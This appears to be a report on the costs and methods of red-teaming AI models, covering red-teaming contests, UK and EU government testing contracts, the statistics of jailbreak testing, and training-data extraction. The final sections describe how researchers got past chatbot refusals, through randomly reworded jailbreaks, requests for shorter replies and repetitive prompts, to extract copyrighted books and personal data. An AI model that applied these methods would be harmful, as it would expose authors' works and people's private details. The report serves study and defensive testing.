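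Prizes are also only part of the cost. Somebody has to write the scenarios, build the simulated tools, run the models, calibrate the judges and hear appeals. Gray Swan and the institutes did much of this work for the 2025 challenge and have not published what it cost. The developers then have to study the attacks and fix their models.

The biggest missing cost is probably the contestants' time. Nobody has published their hours, but at one minute per attempt, 1.8 million attempts would take 30,000 hours. The prizes would then amount to $5.73 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost $1.5 million, most of which the contestants would have borne themselves.

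Even if an attack succeeds cheaply in a contest, a dependable one may cost a criminal more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

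### From a good talker to a technical tester

The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at getting models to break their rules. People like this could do well against chatbots because the whole attack took place in conversation. Contestants needed persistence and a feeling for language, and they could see immediately whether the model had given a forbidden answer.

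Attacking an agent takes more preparation. Fredrikson told Kahn that setting up the test environment and the attack now requires much more technical expertise. For the shop's email agent, the tester would need a copy of the inbox, a simulated refund system and a log of the agent's actions. The tester has to check the log because the agent might never open the persuasive email, or might write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

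Contest organisers do much of this setup for participants. Dziemian and colleagues gave them a web page with the conversation already filled in and a marked space for the attack. A private client with an unusual system may need testers who can also do the setup, so someone who does well in the Arena could lack some of the skills needed for a private job.

Fredrikson says the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has shrunk. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, based on its Discord chat group, but he says keeping them involved has taken a lot of work. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a sales page, puts the community at more than 23,000. Far fewer people compete in any one contest. The 2024 championship and the indirect prompt injection contest each offered $40,000 and drew 631 and 464 participants, respectively. The drop fits Fredrikson's account,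 but two contests with different tasks can't establish a trend.

Beginners can still take up red-teaming. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even in a non-technical subject, could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has easier challenges and training certificates. Other companies also run contests for novices. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced an online game about manipulating AI agents, with $100,000 in prizes, for "anyone who can type".

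### From public contests to private contracts

Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI laboratories. The public site offers only models with safeguards, but the private arenas sometimes include models without them. Participants go through vetting and sign an NDA.

Success in the public contests can lead to this private work. Contestants in Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly practice challenges, build a public record that the company says can get them hired for "high-paying security engagements", though it gives no pay figures. Gray Swan also invites top performers into the group that does its real testing. In the 2025 challenge, the top ten could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

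Contests give Gray Swan a cheap way to recruit testers. Anthropic chose people for its first bounty largely from written applications, whereas Gray Swan can use a leaderboard to see which contestants can jailbreak a model. It still has to vet them, because the leaderboard doesn't show whether they would keep a dangerous answer secret.

Contestants who accept private work also give something up, because the Arena's terms bar the company's current contractors from winning prizes.

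### People against automated attackers

The ban on bots in the Arena's 2025 terms kept the contests fair between people, but developers can use any effective method on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded it for successful attacks and rewarded the defending models for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

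OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people in a copy of the indirect prompt injection contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

GPT-Red was probably much better at this task, though the comparison may exaggerate its lead. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side. GPT-5.1 was in only the second of the original contest's two main waves and received fewer attempts than the other models. If OpenAI took its human results from that contest, people had less time to find GPT-5.1's weaknesses and had 12 other models to attack, while GPT-Red had only one target.

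AI has also done well against people in ordinary security testing. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a December 2025 study with Stanford University that found purpose-built AI agents could outperform most human security professionals at testing a real organisation's network. This takes different skills from manipulating a language model.

It is less clear that automated attackers are better at inventing new kinds of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that uses text imitating a model's own reasoning. But people had used the same general idea in the 2025 agent challenge, and Zou and colleagues listed it among the common strategies. GPT-Red may have found a new version of the idea or rediscovered it.

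OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, after which the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of other, "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded. Developers therefore have good reason to test with attackers not used in the training, including people. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside testers.

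Laboratories that can build something like GPT-Red will probably pay people for fewer routine attempts. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs that refine an existing model, so few other buyers could train one themselves. They may not need to, because Gray Swan offers a custom automated attacker trained on strategies from the Arena, along with testing by its community, in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Contestants who invent a good method may therefore help automate part of their own work, and the Arena's terms do not guarantee them a share of the income.

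Automated testing will still require people to decide which actions an agent must never take, build realistic scenarios and check that a reported success would do harm outside the test. Feffer, Qian and colleagues point out that people also influence automated testing through the instructions they write.

Some demand for human attackers also remains, since sponsors put up $300,000 for the October 2026 contest three months after OpenAI announced GPT-Red. Most of the paid work may go to a small group. Fredrikson has a commercial reason to call skilled testers scarce, because Gray Swan sells access to them, but Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results. If clients mainly want those people, private rates could rise even as the number of paid testers falls.

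## The UK AI Security Institute's testing contracts

Gray Swan has also sold its testing to the UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. DSIT publishes notices of the institute's contracts, so the public can see who did the work, when, and for how much.

### Five contracts that began in 2024

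At least five of the institute's 2024 contracts dealt with attacks on models or with the safeguards against them. Together they were worth almost £1.5 million.

| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value | Award procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Safeguards and hacking ability | January 29 to March 25, 2024 | £128,770 | Direct award |
| Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | February 9 to May 21, 2024 | £107,167, raised to £160,750 | Direct award |
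| Gray Swan | Hacking tests and attacks on agents | June 28 to October 27, 2024 | £440,000 | Call-off |
| Pattern Labs | New attacks and protections | September 17, 2024 to June 16, 2025 | £459,875 | Call-off |
| Faculty | Threat modelling | November 11, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | £298,630 | Call-off |

In a direct award, the department gives a supplier the work without a competition. In a call-off, it chooses from suppliers that have already joined a purchasing scheme, either by holding a small competition among them or by buying directly from one. The notices for these three call-offs do not show which method the department used.

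Contracts Finder (2024), the government website that carries most of the notices, gives little detail about Gray Swan's first contract beyond its title, "Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement". The company's next contract was about twice as long and more than three times as expensive. According to Contracts Finder, Gray Swan had to build two sets of tests. One consisted of private capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model proves it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text, and longer exercises that simulated a complete cyberattack. The other measured how easily attackers could get past the safeguards of AI agents. Only part of the £440,000 therefore paid for red teaming the models themselves.

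Turing Innovations, a company based at the British Library in London, supplied the human experts. Contracts Finder lists the price at the time of the award as £107,166.82. In April 2024 DSIT amended the notice to reflect a change in time and value, raising the price by exactly 50% to £160,750.23. The increase took the contract over the threshold for a second government website, Find Tender, where DSIT published the notice *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. There, DSIT wrote that only Turing Innovations could supply the service "owing to technical reasons", but did not describe them. Neither notice gives the number of experts or their hours, so outsiders can't work out what an expert's time cost.

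Faculty, a British AI company, did work that normally comes before an attack. A Contracts Finder notice describes a partner that would map the weak points of selected closed models, the methods attackers could use and the safeguards they would meet. According to a related notice there, the supplier would also help expand the institute's own classifications of attacks and safeguards. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), names two subcontractors and allows no reimbursable expenses, so Faculty had to cover its costs from the agreed charges.

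Researchers using these notices should check the dates. The notice for Gray Swan's £440,000 contract gives an award date of August 28, 2024, two months after the work began and 20 days after the notice came out.

### A month of planning, then a steady supply of attacks

The contract with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, has the fullest public description of the work. According to the news site PublicTechnology, the company had to spend the first month agreeing the scope with the institute's safeguards researchers, then write a plan for discovering and delivering attacks. For the next five months, its team would continuously supply advice, reports, code and data, and meet an institute researcher weekly for feedback.

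The attacks had to resemble those likely in the real world. They would probably include direct and indirect prompt injection, training-data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from) and adversarial fine-tuning (giving a model extra training that weakens its safeguards). The targets included the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. The institute wanted attacks that could get a model to help with serious crimes, such as developing chemical weapons or interfering in elections. It excluded attacks that only interrupt a service or steal users' data.

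The Contracts Finder notice lists what Pattern Labs might produce: reports and discussions about new attacks, code that carries out the attacks or protects against them, and datasets of requests that models should refuse. It sets no minimum number for any of these. That is reasonable for research, because nobody knows in advance how many new attacks can be found, and a quota could encourage near-copies. But a shop that used the same wording to hire testers for its chatbot would have little to enforce if they produced little of use. The shop already knows its chatbot's rules, so its contract could specify which rules to test, in which languages and with how many attempts.

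The contract ran for six months, and the institute could extend it by three. The work cost about £51,000 a month if the £459,875 covers all nine months, or about £77,000 if it covers only the first six. The lower figure is more likely because the dates in the notice span nine months.

### Secrecy, ownership and payment

DSIT has published a redacted contract with Gray Swan whose title matches the £128,770 award. The department removed the specification and the charges from this *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services*, using an exemption for commercial interests. Two cross-references to annexes appear as word-processor error messages. Most of the remaining text is standard government wording, but a red-teaming buyer can learn a good deal from it.

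Both sides had to keep each other's confidential information secret, even after the contract ended. The confidentiality clause has no expiry date, whereas the one in OpenAI's published extracts lasts two years. Gray Swan also needed written permission to publicise any part of the contract. DSIT, however, could disclose confidential information when Parliament asked, or when the department reasonably considered disclosure appropriate for its public functions.

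The department owned any new intellectual property that Gray Swan created under the contract. Gray Swan kept what it had already developed and received a licence to use the new material commercially. This can suit both sides, since the buyer can rerun the tests without asking and the supplier can build on them for other clients. However, the licence did not override the confidentiality terms, so Gray Swan could not necessarily sell everything it had made.

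DSIT agreed stricter terms with Faculty in another order form, dated December 2024. DSIT redacted the subject of the work. The institute owns the results. Faculty must tell the institute before reusing them, and the institute can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. A tester who hopes to turn a client's project into a product should negotiate the right to reuse results before starting.

Gray Swan had to attend weekly meetings, submit weekly reports and send invoices with a detailed breakdown of what it had delivered. DSIT would pay within 30 days of receiving a valid invoice and could withhold payment for missing or unfinished work. The charges had to include all of Gray Swan's costs. The contract had no option to extend. The published terms contain no bonus for successful attacks, although the redacted pages might include one.

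Under Faculty's December contract, DSIT instead paid monthly for time at agreed rates. The contract ran for three months, with an option for three more. Faculty paid for computing up to a redacted limit, and DSIT covered anything above it. This division matters for automated red teaming because the cost of running models can grow quickly if a test needs more attempts than planned.

Some of the standard terms fit a short testing project poorly. DSIT could end Gray Swan's contract without a reason by giving 90 days' notice, but the work lasted only 56 days. Gray Swan also had to guarantee that it held all the permissions it needed, which can be hard for a red-teamer because the model it attacks may belong to someone other than the client. Each side's general liability was limited to 125% of the charges, or about £161,000 if the charges matched the award notice. Gray Swan's liability for data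 protection failures had a separate limit of £1 million.

### Larger contracts in 2025 and 2026

Many of the institute's larger contracts since then have paid for tests of what models can do, not for red teaming of their safeguards.

Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £999,600 contract for SpecOps, a Seattle company, to design realistic company networks on which the institute could test AI agents' hacking skills. The work ran from March 13 to April 30, 2025. For every task, SpecOps had to supply an automatic grader, an estimate of the human expertise required, and a working solution, which shows that a model that fails the task wasn't attempting something impossible. SpecOps also could not try the tasks on any model that logged them, presumably to keep them from leaking to developers.

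Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, agreed in December 2024 to build private capture-the-flag tests. DSIT estimated the charges at £817,500 and allowed four months for the work, plus another two. Because DSIT had not yet confirmed its budget for the next financial year, either side could end the contract on March 31, 2025 with a month's notice. Missing two agreed milestones in one month counted as a critical failure. The maximum penalty is unclear because the published form has a placeholder for the amount.

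A Contracts Finder notice for similar work, with the same start date, lists a value of £545,000. That is exactly two-thirds of £817,500, so it may be the price of the first four months. If so, the tests cost £136,250 a month, well over twice the rate for Pattern Labs.

In July 2025 DSIT chose Rethink Priorities UK to research and test models' ability to hack and to act on their own. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the contract's value at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. Quality made up 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%.

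Other contracts do not specify the exact projects in advance. Smarter Society received a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside tests, and the Contracts Finder notice also mentions the institute's research on refusals and jailbreaks. Frontier Economics has a £3 million contract that runs from January 2025 to January 2027. According to Contracts Finder, the institute orders each project through an outcome-based statement of work. This lets it buy research it had not thought of when the contract began, but the contract's total value gives little indication of what each project costs.

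One of the institute's 2026 contracts, listed on Contracts Finder (2026), was worth £348,959 and ran from January to July. It concerned the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy or transport, and was not for red teaming. The public record for 2026 is probably incomplete, because DSIT can publish notices long after awarding contracts. It awarded the Smarter Society contract in October 2024 but did not publish the notice until almost a year later.

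In January 2025 the institute also invited companies to discuss a three-year standing arrangement with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) lists "Red-Teaming and Safeguards" as one of nine subjects. Suppliers would need a basic cybersecurity certificate and would have to protect sensitive government material, so a freelancer working from home would probably have to join a company to take part.

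### The European Union's tender

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has bought similar help. In 2025 its AI Office prepared a €9.08 million tender in six parts. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five that cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives budgets of €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for weapons and loss of control.

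FAR.AI, which estimated the cost of jailbreaking leading models, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on weapons. Over three years, it will hold workshops on how attacks might happen, develop tests, red-team models and brief the Commission on new risks. SecureBio and SaferAI are its partners, and three other organisations are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for the lot on manipulation.

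If the full €1.8 million goes to the consortium, it will receive an average of €50,000 a month. That is close to the lower estimate for Pattern Labs, although the currencies differ. But the EU money has to fund six organisations, and red teaming is only one of their tasks.

The European work is also more directly tied to enforcing the law. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice cites the AI Office's powers to monitor compliance and evaluate models, while the UK institute's notices describe the purpose mainly as research to inform decisions. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The developer would have good reason to challenge the evidence for such a request, so the testers need attacks that others can reproduce and grading rules they can defend.

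### A quote for the shop's chatbot

A shop needs a far smaller project. Suppose its chatbot answers in English and Polish and has six important rules, such as never promising a refund and never revealing another customer's order. The shop asks for 50 attempts to break each rule in each language, or 600 altogether.

At ten minutes an attempt, the attacks take 100 hours. Annotation (grading the conversations) takes another 100 if the hours split evenly, as they did in the STAR exercise. At $70 an hour, wages for the 200 hours come to $14,000. The supplier also has to pay for management and a report, and make a profit; the table's figures for these are assumptions.

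| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 attacks | 100 | $7,000 |
| Annotation | 100 | $7,000 |
| Management and report | 40 | $2,800 |
| Margin, at 30% of the final price | | $7,200 |
| **Total** | **240** | **$24,000** |

The shop should get 600 graded conversations, a success rate for each cell, and a finding for every distinct failure. It should also ask for the contract to include a retest, since this quote doesn't. If the testers found ten flaws and replayed each attack 20 times, the retest would add 200 conversations. A program could send most of them, but someone would still have to check the replies.

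### How the quote compares with government rate cards

British public bodies can buy technical services through the Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue where suppliers publish their daily rates. In Digital Marketplace's *Services Rate Card* (2026), one supplier charges £1,600 for an eight-hour day of AI penetration testing (simulated attacks on an AI system), or £200 an hour. The same supplier charges £1,200 a day for ordinary penetration testing to a recognised industry standard and £2,000 a day for AI consultancy.

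The shop's 240 hours equal 30 eight-hour days, which would cost £48,000 at £1,600 a day. Faculty offers an AI safety service, which includes red teaming, for £700 to £3,000 a day, so 30 days would cost £21,000 to £90,000. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the $24,000 quote is about £18,500, below the bottom of that range.

The quote is low because it starts from freelance wages. A consultancy also pays for insurance, sales, training and the days when its staff have no client. The rate-card supplier's price, for example, includes professional indemnity insurance. The shop could save money by hiring experienced testers for the 100 hours of attacks and cheaper staff for much of the annotation. At £1,600 a day, the attacks alone would cost £20,000.

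Suppliers can also mean different things by red teaming. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* offers consultants who simulate attacks suited to a client's system, while Advai sells red teaming alongside automated stress tests and bias checks. The shop should compare the number of attempts, the share people write by hand and the amount of grading, because it can't learn any of these from a daily rate.

The rate of £1,600 a day also gives a rough idea of how many people the government contracts could support. Gray Swan's £128,770 would pay for 80 days of work in an eight-week project, enough for two full-time people. Faculty's £298,630 would also pay for about two people for the length of its contract, and Gray Swan's £440,000 contract would pay for about three. The real numbers may be lower, because specialists in attacking advanced models could well charge more, and the contracts also have to cover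 costs such as computing.

### What 50 clean attempts prove

If the testers make 50 attempts in a cell and the chatbot never breaks the rule, the usual upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 5.8%. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of clean tries, gives almost the same answer. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With 50 clean tries, the limit is 6%. To lower it to 1%, the testers need 300 clean tries in each cell.

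| Clean tries per cell | Upper limit on the failure rate | Total attempts | Wages, with annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 | $14,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 | $28,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,600 | $84,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36,000 | $840,000 |

Whether the extra precision is worth buying depends on the cost of a failure. Say 1,000 customers a month press the chatbot for a refund, and each improper promise costs the shop $50. A 6% failure rate would cost $3,000 a month, and a 1% rate $500. Even if the larger test somehow cut the rate from 6% to 1%, the shop would need 28 months to recover the extra $70,000 in wages. A filter that blocks refund promises would probably be a better use of the money. The larger test would be easier to justify if one failure could expose thousands of customers' addresses.

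The shop can also spend more on some cells than on others. Raising only the two refund cells from 50 tries to 300 would add about $11,700 in wages. The shop could also add tries to any cell where the first 50 produced a borderline reply.

Combining the cells can make the result look better than it is. With 600 clean tries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the average failure rate across all 12 cells. One cell could fail 6% of the time while the other 11 never failed, and the average would still be 0.5%. A supplier that reports only the combined figure could miss a serious weakness in, say, Polish refund requests.

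Testing many cells also increases the chance that at least one result is misleadingly good. If all 12 cells had a true failure rate of 5.8%, there would be a 46% chance that at least one had no failures in its 50 tries. To be 95% confident about all 12 limits at once, the shop would have to accept an upper limit of about 10% for each.

### Why attackers' tries are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is roughly true when a program sends one fixed prompt in 50 new conversations, and the result then applies to that prompt. It is much less true of 50 prompts written by people who are trying to win.

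A tester's prompts resemble each other, so their results are correlated. Suppose the 50 attempts in a cell use five ideas, with ten versions of each. If one version of a false claim about a manager's approval fails, the other nine will probably fail too. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of attempts as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of versions of each idea and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 attempts are equivalent to about 13.5 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 6% to about 20%. If all versions of an idea always succeed or fail together, the 50 attempts are equivalent to five, and the limit is 45%.

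Testers also learn as they go. After a refusal they change the prompt, and after a near miss they try something similar, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Adapting this way helps them find flaws, and forbidding it to get tidier statistics would be foolish. But the failure rate they measure then depends partly on their skill and on when they stop.

Real attackers won't choose their prompts at random from the testers' collection either. If a trick works every time but a tester would think of it in only one attempt out of 500, fifty independent attempts would miss it about 90% of the time. Once a customer discovers it and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed, and the shop's failure rate could quickly rise far above 6% without any change to the chatbot.

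The shop would do better to buy two separate measurements. The supplier can estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes with ordinary customers by grading its answers to a random sample of real questions, with personal details removed. The rule of three suits this sample reasonably well. For deliberate attacks, the shop should ask how many different ideas the testers tried, how many people worked on them separately, and how often the best attack succeeded when repeated.

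## Extracting training data from ChatGPT and later models

A tester who gets a chatbot to write a paragraph from a novel has to show that the model memorized it, because the model could have imitated the author's style or combined common phrases. It is easier to show that a chatbot promised a refund, since the tester can point to the promise.

Most of the public evidence on training-data extraction comes from researchers at universities and AI companies, not from paid contractors. These researchers have published enough about their methods and costs for a buyer to work out what a contract would need.

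### Why models memorise text

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it also learns some passages word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models may memorise between 0.1 and 10% of the sequences in their training data.

Language models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated during training. A famous quotation may appear on thousands of websites, and a developer may also train on the same data several times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data several times. Removing duplicate documents before training reduced memorisation only slightly in one family of open models that they tested.

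Larger models also memorise more. In a billion tokens of output, the researchers recovered about 630,000 different 50-token passages from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 2.9 million from one with 65 billion. Memorisation can also depend on the language. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to memorise more from languages with less text available than from similar languages with more.

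Distinctive text provides the best evidence of memorization, because the general patterns that help a model finish an ordinary sentence don't help it guess a web address full of random characters. ChatGPT produced several such web addresses and an exact Bitcoin address, which it could hardly have done without storing them.

### What counts as a match

The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), takes 100 tokens from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and compares its continuation with the other 50, called the suffix. A verbatim match requires all 50 tokens (about 38 words) to be identical.

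Nasr and colleagues chose 50 tokens after checking for overlaps between a large training collection and news articles written too late to be in it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

If the model writes "Mom" where the book has "Mum", the passage doesn't count as an exact match. A near-verbatim match allows a few differences. In one test of ChatGPT, allowing up to five different tokens out of 50 raised the share of passages that counted from 3.5% to 7.5%.

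A tester who can see the model's internal probabilities can also calculate how likely it is to produce a suffix, without having to generate it. The tester multiplies together the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the prefix and the tokens before it. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Text the model has not memorised usually has a far lower probability, because many other words could come next at every step.

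The amount of training data a tester can extract depends on how much text the tester supplies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could be extracted from one model with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. An extraction percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the prefix length.

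### A small chance over many tries

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it from the prefix. For a passage right at that minimum, the chance of getting it at least once builds up just as it does for repeated jailbreak attempts, if the tries are independent:

| Tries | Chance of producing the passage at least once |
|---|---|
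| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

At a tenth of a cent per try, 3,000 tries cost $3. An attacker who doesn't already know the passage would still have to work out which of the 3,000 replies contained it. But if a million users each sent the same prefix once, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage without trying to extract anything.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted the model with short snippets from the web and searched Google by hand for its output. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, roughly 0.00001% of the training data.

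Nasr and colleagues replaced the hand searches with a program. They combined four public training collections into a nine-terabyte reference corpus and looked for matches of at least 50 tokens. They repeated the old attack on open models and recovered hundreds of thousands or even millions of different passages from most of them. The attack had apparently always worked well, but earlier researchers could not check enough of the output.

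ChatGPT at first seemed much safer, with only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonging to a matching passage. The researchers then found that an odd, repetitive task could make the model abandon its usual chatbot behaviour and produce unrelated text, some of it copied verbatim from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 of queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later put the total at 27,171, or less than a cent each. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

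In the 2023 study, 16.9% of the outputs the researchers tested contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% included real details the researchers found in the corpus.

The $200 did not cover the researchers' time or the computing needed to check the results. Building the search index and running all the study's searches took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores. The corpus was also incomplete. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 on the web, but the program had matched only 70.

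Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and gave it 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked that particular attack. Other people had noticed the same behaviour in August without realising that the output came from the training data.

The 2025 paper added a second attack. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train some models on their own examples, to make GPT-3.5 continue text instead of chatting. Afterwards, 23.7% of the model's replies to random snippets contained memorised passages that were not in the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The researchers expected this attack to be harder to block without major changes to the service. The repetitive task worked much less well on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it recovered text from 23 documents for $113, almost $5 per document.

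Ordinary tests could easily have missed how much ChatGPT had memorised. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages it was known to have memorised, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model without the chat training completed 75%. A developer that wants to know what its chatbot has memorised should therefore also give testers the version of the model from before chat training.

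### Whole books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues wanted to know how much of a particular book a model had memorised, since copyright cases are about particular works. They tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. They chose half of the books at random and the rest by hand. The hand-picked half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

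Their program started a new 100-token test every ten characters throughout each book. It then calculated what share of the book fell inside at least one suffix that the model was likely enough to produce. The more than 3,000 experiments took 394 days of computing on a single graphics chip, or about three hours each.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Averages hid some striking exceptions, though. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3 overall, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that each of three models could produce, depending on the minimum probability per passage:

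| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three had trained on Books3. By contrast, none could produce even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the Meta lawsuit. Memorisation also varied by developer. At the study's usual minimum of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size.

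The test requires half of the text as prefixes, so these percentages don't mean that someone could easily copy a book this way. The researchers therefore tried to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave the model the first few words and used a program of about 100 lines to feed its output back to it. Apart from chapter headings, which the program supplied, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is identical. The researchers call this an extreme case.

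### Whole books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards and their probabilities are usually hidden. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers used 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright, and mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well.

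The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If its answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until it refused, finished or reached a limit. After the opening, all the text came from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that randomly changes the wording of the request until one version works.

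Only long matches counted. A program joined nearby matching stretches and threw out any result with fewer than 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs went as follows:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost | Cost per 1,000 words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | $1.57 |
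| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | $0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | $0.04 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | $0.15 |

The costs cover the requests to continue, not the jailbreak attempts, and the last column assumes a book of 80,000 words. GPT-4.1 cost the least because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude cost so much mainly because Anthropic charged more for long conversations.

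Costs also varied between books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | $55.41 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $77.12 |
| *The Hobbit* | $134.87 | $0.16 | $0.52 | $23.40 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | $124.49 | $0.16 | $0.36 | $42.36 |

A buyer can't tell from the cost of a run how much text it recovered. Trying to extract *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 cost $42.36 and recovered 1.3% of the book, or about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but none of its text was close enough to the original to count as recovered. Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less.

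The developers' safeguards failed in different ways. Gemini sometimes stopped and returned a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers got around this by changing the settings and the request. Claude stopped refusing once they asked for shorter replies. GPT-4.1 produced more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried refused requests, so its 4% result partly reflects the method.

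Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the developers. They adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly reported a single run. The study shows that all four models had memorised parts of books and that outsiders could extract some of that text, but not which model had memorised the most or how the companies' later models would behave.

The researchers notified the four developers on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot, though the researchers do not say whether their work contributed to that. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

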